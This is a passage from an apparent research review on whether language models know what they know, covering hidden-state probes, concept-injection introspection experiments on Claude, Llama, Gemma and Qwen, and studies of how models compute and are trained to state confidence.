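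In one task, the models had to give the catalogue number of a cybersecurity technique or weakness from its description. An answer counted as an error if the number did not exist. Hidden states alone detected these errors well, but adding them to the combined classifier improved it by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. There was little room for improvement, at least for Qwen, where the catalogue numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. The same number could also appear in both training and test answers, so a classifier could memorize particular invented numbers.

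The hidden states helped more on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the classifier also received the model's full response, but it remained clearly above zero. Li and colleagues conclude that a probe's score when used alone is a poor guide to how much it adds. Their two tasks support this, because the hidden states scored higher alone on the task where they added less.

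### Knowing that a problem is unsolvable and saying so

A model's written answer may differ from any judgement contained in its output probabilities. In earlier studies of maths problems, models often had an internal signal that a problem was unsolvable but answered it anyway. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, looked for the source of this mismatch.

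Two linear probes were trained on hidden states recorded as the models wrote out their working. The "knowledge" probe predicts whether a problem is solvable. The "verbalization" probe predicts whether the model will treat it as solvable, as judged by another language model. One problem asks how many licence plates have two different letters if the two letters must be the same. Llama-3.1-8B gave a number, although the knowledge probe classified the problem as unsolvable. The verbalization probe correctly predicted that the model would treat it as solvable.

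Across seven models with 4 to 31 billion parameters, the knowledge probe's AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.87 and the verbalization probe's from 0.83 to 0.94. The cosine between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. In the models that reason at length before answering, the knowledge signal was readable from the start and stayed fairly level, while the verbalization signal grew as the text went on.

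Xiros and colleagues then told the models that a problem was very likely unsolvable. On unsolvable problems, this hint changed only the verbalization probe's prediction in 55% of cases for Gemma-4-31B, and only the knowledge probe's prediction in 8%. The pattern was weaker in the other models. The researchers infer that a hint changes what the model says but has little effect on what it understands.

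The experiment's design is biased towards that conclusion. Both probes were trained on data that mixed the different prompts. A hint doesn't change whether a problem is solvable, so the knowledge probe learns to ignore whatever the hint changes in the hidden states. The hint does change what the model writes, so the verbalization probe learns to track those same changes. The verbalization probe is also applied to text in which the model may already have stated its verdict. Finally, two probes fitted to noisy data will differ somewhat in direction even if they are meant to detect the same thing, so a cosine below 1 is weak evidence of two separate representations.

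Steering experiments gave mixed evidence that the models use these directions. In Qwen3-4B, pushing the hidden states along both directions made the model declare more unsolvable problems unsolvable. It also made the model give up on as many as 60% to 80% of solvable ones, up from 1%, unless the researchers steered only at tokens where the knowledge probe gave a positive reading. In Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed the probes' readings but had no measurable effect on how often the models declined. Those two models may therefore not use the knowledge direction, even though an observer can read it. The study didn't compare the knowledge probe with the models' output probabilities, so by the tests above its results can't distinguish concealment from a badly placed threshold.

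### Two answers to the same question

A probe applied while a model is reasoning may predict success only because it detects which questions are hard. Comparing answers to a single question, as *Inside-Out* does, also helps with this problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested for it on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times.

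Each question gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each question and took the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, leaving out any answer that stated a conclusion within those tokens. A probe on these states predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the same tokens. By itself, this gap suggests that the hidden states contain a lot of information about correctness that the token probabilities don't.

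Most of the hidden states' advantage disappeared once the comparison included the question's difficulty. On 1,164 new questions, the hidden states scored 0.683, while token probabilities combined with six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, scored 0.681. Using everything together gave 0.734, but the margin of error for that improvement just includes zero. Kirin does not estimate what share of the signal is difficulty, because two predictors can score the same while using different information.

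A question's difficulty can't explain why one answer to it is right and another wrong. Kirin found 73 such pairs of answers in the held-out set, and the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of them, compared with 52% for the token probabilities and question features. With so few pairs, the true figure for the probe could be anywhere from about 64% to 83%, but it is clearly above chance.

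The signal was also present in the text, though. A simple classifier that counted words and letter sequences in the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of the pairs, and a small language model trained to read that text did so in 72%. Both may have detected signs that an answer was reaching its conclusion early, since the wrong answer concluded sooner than the right one in most pairs. The probe picked the correct answer in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the rest, which is no better than chance.

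The within-question result has not so far been replicated in other settings. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of pairs on school maths problems, and in 57% on another model from the same family. Neither figure is clearly different from chance. Kirin also tried seven ways of steering the model towards correct answers, and none consistently improved its success rate.

A probe of the hidden states was at best slightly better than surface features at picking correct answers from finished ones. When Kirin used a probe to choose one of four completed answers, it picked a correct one for 34 of the 39 questions that had both right and wrong answers. A selector that used only features such as length and whether the answer had a final line picked correctly for 35, because in most groups at least one answer never reached a usable conclusion. After Kirin resampled until all four answers were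 usable, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions and the selector on 24, a difference too small to show that the probe was better.

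## The case that models can inspect and report their own states

The most ambitious position holds that language models have some working access to their own internal states. If so, researchers might be able to find out whether a model knows a fact by asking it instead of using a probe. But most of the experiments behind this position don't concern knowledge or competence. In the best-known ones, researchers insert a concept such as bread into a model's hidden states and check whether the model detects it.

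### A light definition and a strong one

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a deliberately light definition of introspection. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and a causal process links that state to the report. They applied this definition to two cases using Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini was prompted to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, and its description included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini can't do that, and the description was most likely an imitation of how people write about writing.

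In the other case, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature was high or low. This setting controls how randomly tokens are chosen, and neither the prompt nor the training data reveals its current value. At a low temperature, Gemini noted that its replies had been consistent and focused, and correctly estimated that the setting was low. At a high temperature, the same prompt did not produce an accurate report. They count the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the report.

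In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues count a model as introspecting only if it judges its own state better than another model could from the same prompt and output. Otherwise, anyone reading the same text could have made the same estimate. In their experiments, models judged their own sampling temperature no better than they judged another model's.

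In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) defend a strong definition of introspection, in which one process monitors a separate process in the same system. They point out that a model deciding whether a film review is positive also reads the answer from its hidden states, and nobody calls that introspection. They argue that even a correct report of a state that no outsider can see is not enough, because ordinary computation could produce it.

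### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* describes a test of whether models can predict their own behavior. For example, the researchers asked a model what the second character of its answer to a prompt would be, then ran the prompt separately and checked. Without training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 such examples raised its accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

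The researchers then trained GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour. Llama predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. The researchers also changed the behaviour of a model trained to predict itself, without giving it new examples of self-prediction, and its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour.

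The simplest explanation is self-simulation, in which the model starts computing its answer and reads a property of that answer from the result. This gives the model an advantage over an outsider, but it doesn't require a process that monitors the computation. It would also explain why the models did poorly when the behaviour involved a long output, such as a story.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song et al., 2025) found no such advantage in models without this training. The study asked open models to judge sentences, for instance on whether they were grammatical, and compared the judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. According to van Duijn and colleagues' summary, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. Competent models probably agree about most sentences, so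 an advantage would be hard to detect. Still, the two studies together suggest that models predict themselves more readily with training than without it.

### Labels made from a model's own activations

In neurofeedback experiments, people watch a live measure of their brain activity and learn to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues adapted this method to language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025). They chose a direction in a model's hidden states and labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to how far its average hidden state lay along that direction. They then showed the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one. Because the labels came from the model's own activations, the researchers took success as evidence that the model could monitor those activations.

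The sentences described moral and immoral acts. Llama-3.1-8B improved as it saw more examples, and did best when the direction came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral acts. It did worse on directions without a clear meaning, especially those along which the activations varied little. Its accuracy was also well below an ideal observer's, so Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their own activity.

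Singh and colleagues suggest that the model was simply learning to sort moral acts from immoral ones. To test this, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, so its direction no longer had a meaning. The accuracy of both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fell close to that of always choosing the more common label. They also trained a classifier on the vectors at layer 0, before the network had processed the sentence, to predict the labels for the directions along which activations varied most. The classifier did about as well as the language model, and sometimes better.

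Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations, for example by writing a sentence that produced a requested label. The same objection applies, because once a model has worked out that label 1 means "immoral", it only has to write about something immoral. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) likewise concludes that these experiments don't ensure privileged access to the activations the model is supposed to control.

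The shuffled-label result undermines the original evidence, but it doesn't show that models lack access to their own activations. A probe fitted to random labels gives an arbitrary direction among thousands. Even a system with full access to the activations might not identify that direction from the few hundred examples in the prompt.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, tests whether a model can report the strength of its competing internal beliefs, which should be harder to guess from the text. For example, if a prompt contains evidence that the capital of France is Rome, Paris and Rome may compete inside the model. The researchers sorted the strength of each belief into three classes and asked the model to predict the class. For the original belief (Paris, in this example), Llama 3-70B was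 right 46% of the time, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common class. A classifier that Singh and colleagues gave only the layer-0 vectors for the equivalents of "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a hidden state for the contrary belief without changing the text, and the model's reports shifted in the expected direction. Singh and colleagues reply that this shows the state affects the report, not that the model inspects the state. The light definition requires only a causal link and an accurate report, and the experiment supports the causal link better than it supports accuracy.

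Singh and colleagues state a formal condition for privileged access. For a text *t* with hidden states *h(t)* and label *y*, the mutual information *I(t; y)*, which measures how much the text reveals about the label, should be low, while *I(h(t); y)* should be high. An unaltered model can never meet this condition as literally stated, because the text determines the hidden states and the hidden states determine the label. The text must therefore contain all the information about the label, so the condition makes sense only for an observer who can't run the model. Altering the hidden states directly avoids the problem, because the label can then change while the text stays the same.

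### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. The experiment has four steps:

1. Record the hidden state just before the model answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a vector for the concept of bread.
2. Explain to the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations.
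3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about, while adding the vector at one layer from just before the question until the end of the reply.
4. Have another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge the reply. It counts as a success if it is coherent, names the right concept, and reports a detection before mentioning that concept.

The order matters in the last step because a strong enough injection makes the model talk about bread, and the model could then infer what had happened from its own words. Lindsey rules this out by requiring the causal link between the state and the report to be internal. Lindsey also requires the model to represent that it is in the state, not just mention the concept, which brings the definition closer to the strong one. Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for this representation is only indirect.

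Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production Claude models reported one. Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1, while the other Claude models mostly had lower success rates that did not closely follow their general capability. Models trained only to continue text often reported thoughts that weren't there, and none had a success rate above its own false alarm rate.

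Most injections still went unreported. When Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean", the model once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Weak injections often had no visible effect, and very strong ones produced garbled text.

Several controls addressed simpler explanations:

- An injection might make the model say yes to anything. But it did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.
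- The model might report a detection as an excuse to talk about the concept. But when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.
- Any disturbance might be enough. Random vectors did produce some reports, but only at about four times the usual strength, and then in only 9 of 100 trials.

Describing the experiment to the model seems to help a great deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

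Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a check a model might make in ordinary use. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey had also injected the vector for bread into the hidden states before that word, Claude said the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible conversation.

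### Repeating the experiment on open models

Claude's weights aren't public, so other researchers have had to use open models, with mixed results. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found only a general tendency to say yes. Across 40 combinations of injection layer and strength, an injection pushed the model towards "yes" by practically the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or about whether humans can breathe underwater. The paper notes that larger models may not have this problem.

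Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found a stronger effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (*Latent Introspection*, 2026). They injected a concept vector while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking about the injection. Any remaining trace of the concept had to come from the stored results of that exchange, which attention heads can still read. They measured the probability of "yes" as the next word rather than sampling answers.

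Without further explanation, an injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, including the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, an injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. In probabilities computed from intermediate layers, the signal emerged around layer 48 of 64, peaked near layer 60 and faded in the last two or three layers. A test based on sampled answers could have missed the signal.

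The model's answers to factual questions with clear answers barely changed. But its answers to a group of questions that often confuse it, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted towards "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in some conditions by more than its answers to the question about injections. Some of the effect may therefore be a general disturbance of uncertain answers. The researchers also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. Under the best prompt, the prediction near the last layer was right 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread, a pattern that random noise could not produce.

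The effect of the prompt is hard to reconcile with reliable introspection. Falsely telling the model that the researchers had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, the helpful document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang and colleagues, traces how detection works in Gemma-3-27B. At the best setting, the model reported about 39% of injections, covering 500 concepts, and gave no false alarms. The researchers identified two main groups of features:

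- **Evidence carriers** become more active soon after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and different concepts activate different ones. Some relate to the concept, such as geological terms for granite.
- **Gates**, in later layers, push the model towards answering "No" by default. The evidence carriers suppress them, which allows the model to report a detection.

Resetting the main gates to the level they have without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their level from an injected run into an ordinary one made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. This resembles a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where recognising a name suppresses a default tendency to decline to answer.

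Training seems to create the gating. Before chat training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, which has published versions from each stage of training, reliable detection first appeared when the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies.

Macar and colleagues also found that detecting an injected concept and naming it depend on largely different layers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by Lederman and Mahowald, similarly argues that models can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying what. The models often guess a common word, such as "apple".

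Models can also be affected by an injected state without reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a state associated with pain into models. The state changed their behaviour, and an observer could still decode it at the point where the answer formed. Training could teach a model to name the state without error. Without that training, models reported it at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched controls.

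### Tampering or a strange prompt

Singh and colleagues accept that a model detecting an injection has information an outsider reading the text lacks. But they doubt that the model recognises the injection as a change to its internal states. It may only notice that something is odd, as it would with a strange sentence in the prompt.

They therefore added trials that had no injection but whose prompts included statements such as "You can't stop thinking about" followed by a concept. When the models could choose only between an injected thought and nothing unusual, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B reported some of the real injections and few false ones, much as Claude had. But they also labelled some of the strange prompts as injected thoughts. When prompt manipulation was added as a third choice, neither model could reliably tell it from an injection. Llama was near chance and biased towards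 reporting an injection, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported anything with either set of choices.

This is good evidence against a dependable ability to recognise tampering, but the test has two weaknesses. First, the statements were visible in the prompt, so a model could have identified those trials by reading. The models' failure to do so suggests that they struggled with the task itself, whatever access they have to their hidden states. Second, the injections that worked best came very early in the network, at layer 2 in six of eight settings, where the hidden states are still close to the input. An injection there may be nearly equivalent to different text. Both Lindsey and Macar et al. got their best results much later in the network, though the search by Singh et al. did include later layers.

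The best reply comes from Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. Their prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and they inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must give the label of the altered token or answer "none", so a general preference for "yes" wouldn't help it. Because they read the answer from the first output token, the model can't draw on words it has already written, and no other model has to judge the answer. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the tokens.

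| Model | Correct token named after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten tokens would be right 10% of the time. Injecting random vectors of the same size gave worse results than that, and the model rarely named the position of the concept's word when the researchers put the word in the text instead of injecting the concept. Some failures don't show in the averages, such as LLaMA correctly answering "none" only 13% of the time with shuffled digits as labels. The researchers had also selected the 300 concepts that each model located best.

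The researchers found "gate" attention heads in the middle layers that influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer that influence which token it names. When they copied gate outputs from an injection at one token and router outputs from an injection at another, the models named the token from the router injection in 38% to 40% of trials and the token from the gate injection in 3% to 5%.

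Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspective access, rather than an alternative to it, if the anomaly is inside the model, causes the report through an internal route, and doesn't simply make the model output the word for the answer. This is a reasonable reply under the light definition, and it makes part of the dispute about what "introspection" means. It doesn't meet the strong definition, because a network could detect an out-of-place vector with the same mechanism that detects an out-of-place word. Their text control doesn't settle this, since a different word in a list of ten may not seem odd at all.

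### Evidence for a separate monitor

Singh and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't establish the strong kind of introspection, because the definition concerns how a model produces its reports. They look to research on people for the kind of evidence that could establish it. Two people can be equally accurate at a task while one is much better at sensing when they are wrong. Interfering with parts of the prefrontal cortex can damage this sense without making people worse at the task.

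For a language model, comparable evidence would be a set of components whose removal makes the model's reports about its answers unreliable but leaves the answers unchanged. Ideally, researchers would also find a change that makes the answers worse while the reports stay accurate and reflect the decline. The components would have to respond to the computation that produces an answer, not just to the features of the question that the computation also responds to.

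The experiments on Gemma-3-27B provide partial evidence that models can inspect and report their own states. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that, when added to the network, raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false alarms. It worked largely by strengthening existing mechanisms. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a change in how readily the model reports an anomaly, which leaves open whether the anomaly detector is a separate monitor. The gate heads found by Zou and colleagues raise the same question. They affect the report, but the experiment didn't test whether the model's performance on other tasks stayed intact.

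### From a planted concept to missing knowledge

Researchers add an injected vector to a model's hidden states. A model that doesn't know a footballer's birthplace has no such vector, so a circuit that responds to tampering may not respond to ordinary gaps in knowledge.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can report an internal value accurately when it occurs naturally but fail when it is artificially replaced. The researchers trained models, mainly Llama-3.2-1B, to report an internal quantity such as the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary training, the reports matched the neuron's natural values well on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports no longer followed it for neurons in late layers, away from the end of the text.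 The models had learned to estimate the activation from other information that usually accompanies it, a failure known as causal bypass.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, reporting planted values correctly but not natural ones. Tang and colleagues therefore require success on both. Models trained on a mixture of natural and planted values met this requirement for many neurons, but not for neurons or layers left out of training. The attention heads that carried the two kinds of signal overlapped only partly. This gives some hope that the machinery for detecting planted signals also helps detect natural ones, though the machinery is not identical.

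A test of whether a model detects its own ignorance would also need both kinds of evidence. The model's statements about whether it knows a fact would have to match its success on ordinary questions, including ones that other models answer differently. Those statements would also have to change when researchers alter the relevant internal signal by a normal amount without changing the question. The steering experiments on familiar names come closest, but they mostly measured refusals, often used very large changes, and altered familiarity rather than knowledge of a particular fact.

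Gottesman and Geva's method of training a model further on one subject suggests a more natural test. Researchers could ask the model, before and after the training, whether it can answer a particular question about that subject. If its reply changed along with its accuracy, the wording of the question could not explain the change. Researchers would still have to show that the reply depended on the newly stored fact and not just on the subject's name becoming more familiar.

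Even a model that passed a test of introspection might not recognise its false beliefs. A mechanism that detects internal anomalies would probably miss an error such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, because the model retrieves the wrong answer much as it retrieves a correct one.

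## What a stated confidence tracks, and what training changes

Most users can't see a model's hidden states or token probabilities. They can only ask how sure it is and get a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". That reply may come from an evaluation of the answer, or it may only imitate how people express confidence in similar answers. Even if the model does evaluate its answer, it might rate the answer highly because it gives the same one every time, whether or not that answer is right.

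### When the model rates its answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested two hypotheses about when a model computes the confidence it states, mainly using Gemma 3 27B. The just-in-time hypothesis is that the model works out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, by looking back at the question and the answer. The cached retrieval hypothesis is that the model evaluates the answer while producing it, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked.

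The prompt contained, in order, a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, a list of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. The hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the hidden state at the line break can't depend on the list of ratings. If that state already contains a rating that the model later uses, the just-in-time hypothesis is wrong.

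The researchers first steered the model along a direction, the difference between its average hidden states for 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not simply mark correctness. Adding it at the line break raised the model's rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

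Next, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which pushed the rating down to the lowest class. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in layer 25 alone recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's hidden state recovered none. In the reverse test, they left the answer intact and replaced the hidden state at the line break with an average. This disrupted some ratings, again most strongly around layer 25.

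They also moved the line break's hidden state from one question to another. Moving it from a low-rated answer to a high-rated one lowered the rating, and the reverse raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had less effect. This is probably the most convincing test, because the rating moved towards the other question's while the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same.

Finally, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens to find out how the information travels. When they stopped the final colon from attending to the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant token. Stopping every later token from attending to the last word of the answer changed 50% of ratings, but only 20% if the line break could still attend to it. Stopping the colon from attending directly to the line break had no effect in this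 prompt, where more than a hundred tokens between them could pass the information on. In a much shorter prompt, it changed up to 21% of ratings.

The order of the layers and the blocking results both favour cached retrieval. Several effects were modest, which suggests that the line break is only one of the places where the model stores its confidence, and Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval as the main route but not the only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering, replacing the hidden state at the line break made no difference, perhaps because the reasoning text held the same information.

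Most of the changes were also small compared with those in the experiments on familiar names. The weaker steering kept hidden states within their ordinary range, but the stronger steering pushed them slightly outside it.

The experiments show that a rating is available before the model reads the request for one, but not that the model computes a rating automatically in an ordinary conversation, where nothing suggests that anyone will check the answer. The prompt in the experiments opened by telling the model that it would see a question and an answer it had previously given, which already hints at a review.

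### What goes into the rating

The simplest way for a model to rate an answer would be to reuse the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues summarised these probabilities in six ways, including their average and minimum. Together, the six measures explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. They conclude that the rating reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

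A richer evaluation is not necessarily more accurate. Gemma's ratings predicted whether its answers were right with an AUROC of only 0.71, and Qwen's with 0.65. Gemma's average token probability, which the model had already computed, did slightly better than its rating, at 0.75. So whatever the extra 38% consists of, it did not make the rating a better predictor of correctness than token probability.

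*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up by one of the researchers, suggests what some of the rest may be. Models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they decided whether to give the answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The table covers Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, each on two sets of questions.

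| Measure | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for the later decision, minus AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
| Rating in words | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 |

The ratings usually predicted what the model would do with its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right. This gap alone doesn't prove much, because if a model gave its answer whenever its confidence was above 60%, the rating would predict the decision perfectly, however poorly it tracked correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness at close to chance.

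Kumaran calls the rating a readout of "commit-readiness", the model's disposition to stand behind its answer. The remainder could also be a random error in how the model evaluates an answer, if the same error also affects whether the model gives that answer. Either way, the remainder does little to show whether the answer is true.

Other experiments also suggest that models favour their own answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) had models rate their confidence in answers that the researchers chose. Models gave the standard correct answer only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. When a model had got a question wrong, it rated its own answer about as highly as the correct one. This may be more because the model believes the answer than because it wrote it, since it would presumably also favour that answer if someone else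 had written it.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that push such ratings up. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, they selected wrong answers that the model rated much higher than the correct answers substituted for them. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for much of the difference. Steering these components on the full set of obscure factual questions reduced Qwen's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.49 to 0.11. Researchers can therefore correct inflated ratings inside the network, but better calibration doesn't mean the ratings separate correct answers from wrong ones any better.

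Stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked for it. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), the tested model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, but in 80% when it had to choose a number. Frontier models' stated confidence can also be a poor guide to correctness. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on identifying the answer written by a seventeen-year-old. Claude Fable 5's confidence was only weakly correlated with correctness (0.12), and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. The task is narrow and unusual, so these results may not carry over to how the models rate ordinary factual answers.

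### Accuracy and consistency

If stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness, one remedy is to train models on their own record of right and wrong answers. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. Like Kadavath and colleagues, they added an extra output to the network and trained the two together, in this case by adjusting a small set of added weights. They held out whole topics, such as ophthalmology, for testing.

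Before training, the percentages in the models' written replies had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the confidence read from the extra output had a correlation of 0.73. This comparison exaggerates what the models learned. Probes on unaltered models often predict success fairly well, so some of the improvement probably came from the change in how confidence was measured.

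Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was tracking. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ

Here *M* is the number of options and *p*ⱼ is the probability of option *j*. The entropy *H* is largest when all the options are equally likely, which makes the consistency 0. If the model puts all its probability on one option, *H* is 0 and the consistency is 1. Suppose the question is which city is the capital of Australia:

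| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably right | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Reliably wrong | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Undecided | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Suppose one model always names Canberra as Australia's capital and another always names Sydney. If stated confidence tracked accuracy, it would be high for the first model and low for the second, but if it tracked consistency, it would be equally high for both.

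On the held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was high for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess among four options, although its true accuracy was often much lower.

Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out arithmetic topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training data included multiplication by larger numbers. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and academic subjects, the models' confidence followed consistency again. Across individual questions, confidence moved closer to consistency as similarity to the training data decreased.

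The models learned early in training to track how consistent their answers were. With more training on academic and medical questions, their confidence came to match their accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on held-out topics. They seem to have learned a general way to judge the consistency of their answers, and also how accurate they were on particular kinds of question. Yax and colleagues compare the first to first-person knowledge and the second to third-person knowledge, since an observer could also learn how accurate a model is on each kind of question.

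Consistency is easy to compute from a model's output probabilities, so the extra output might have been based only on them. To check, the researchers retrained the models with the extra output attached halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy dropped to 0.55, and the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared. But confidence still followed consistency, which makes a simple leak from the final layer unlikely. The researchers didn't test whether one model could learn to predict another's consistency equally well, so it is unclear how much of this "first-person" knowledge is private.

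The distinction between consistency and accuracy matters most when a model repeats the same mistake, such as always giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. On most questions, though, the two go together, and the differences outside arithmetic were small. On average, trained confidence correlated with consistency only 0.12 more strongly than with accuracy. Training therefore gave the models confidence estimates that are useful on new topics but predictably miss consistent mistakes.

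### Training the model's own words

Yax and colleagues' training left the networks unable to answer questions. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, instead trained models to answer trivia questions and to report whether they knew the answers. They put each question to a model directly and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. They scored the yes-or-no replies with

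*d*′(type 2) = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model says "yes" for questions it answers correctly, and the false alarm rate is how often it says "yes" for questions it gets wrong. The function *z* converts each rate to a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the center, so a rate of 50% becomes 0. If the two rates are equal, the score is 0, however often the model says "yes".

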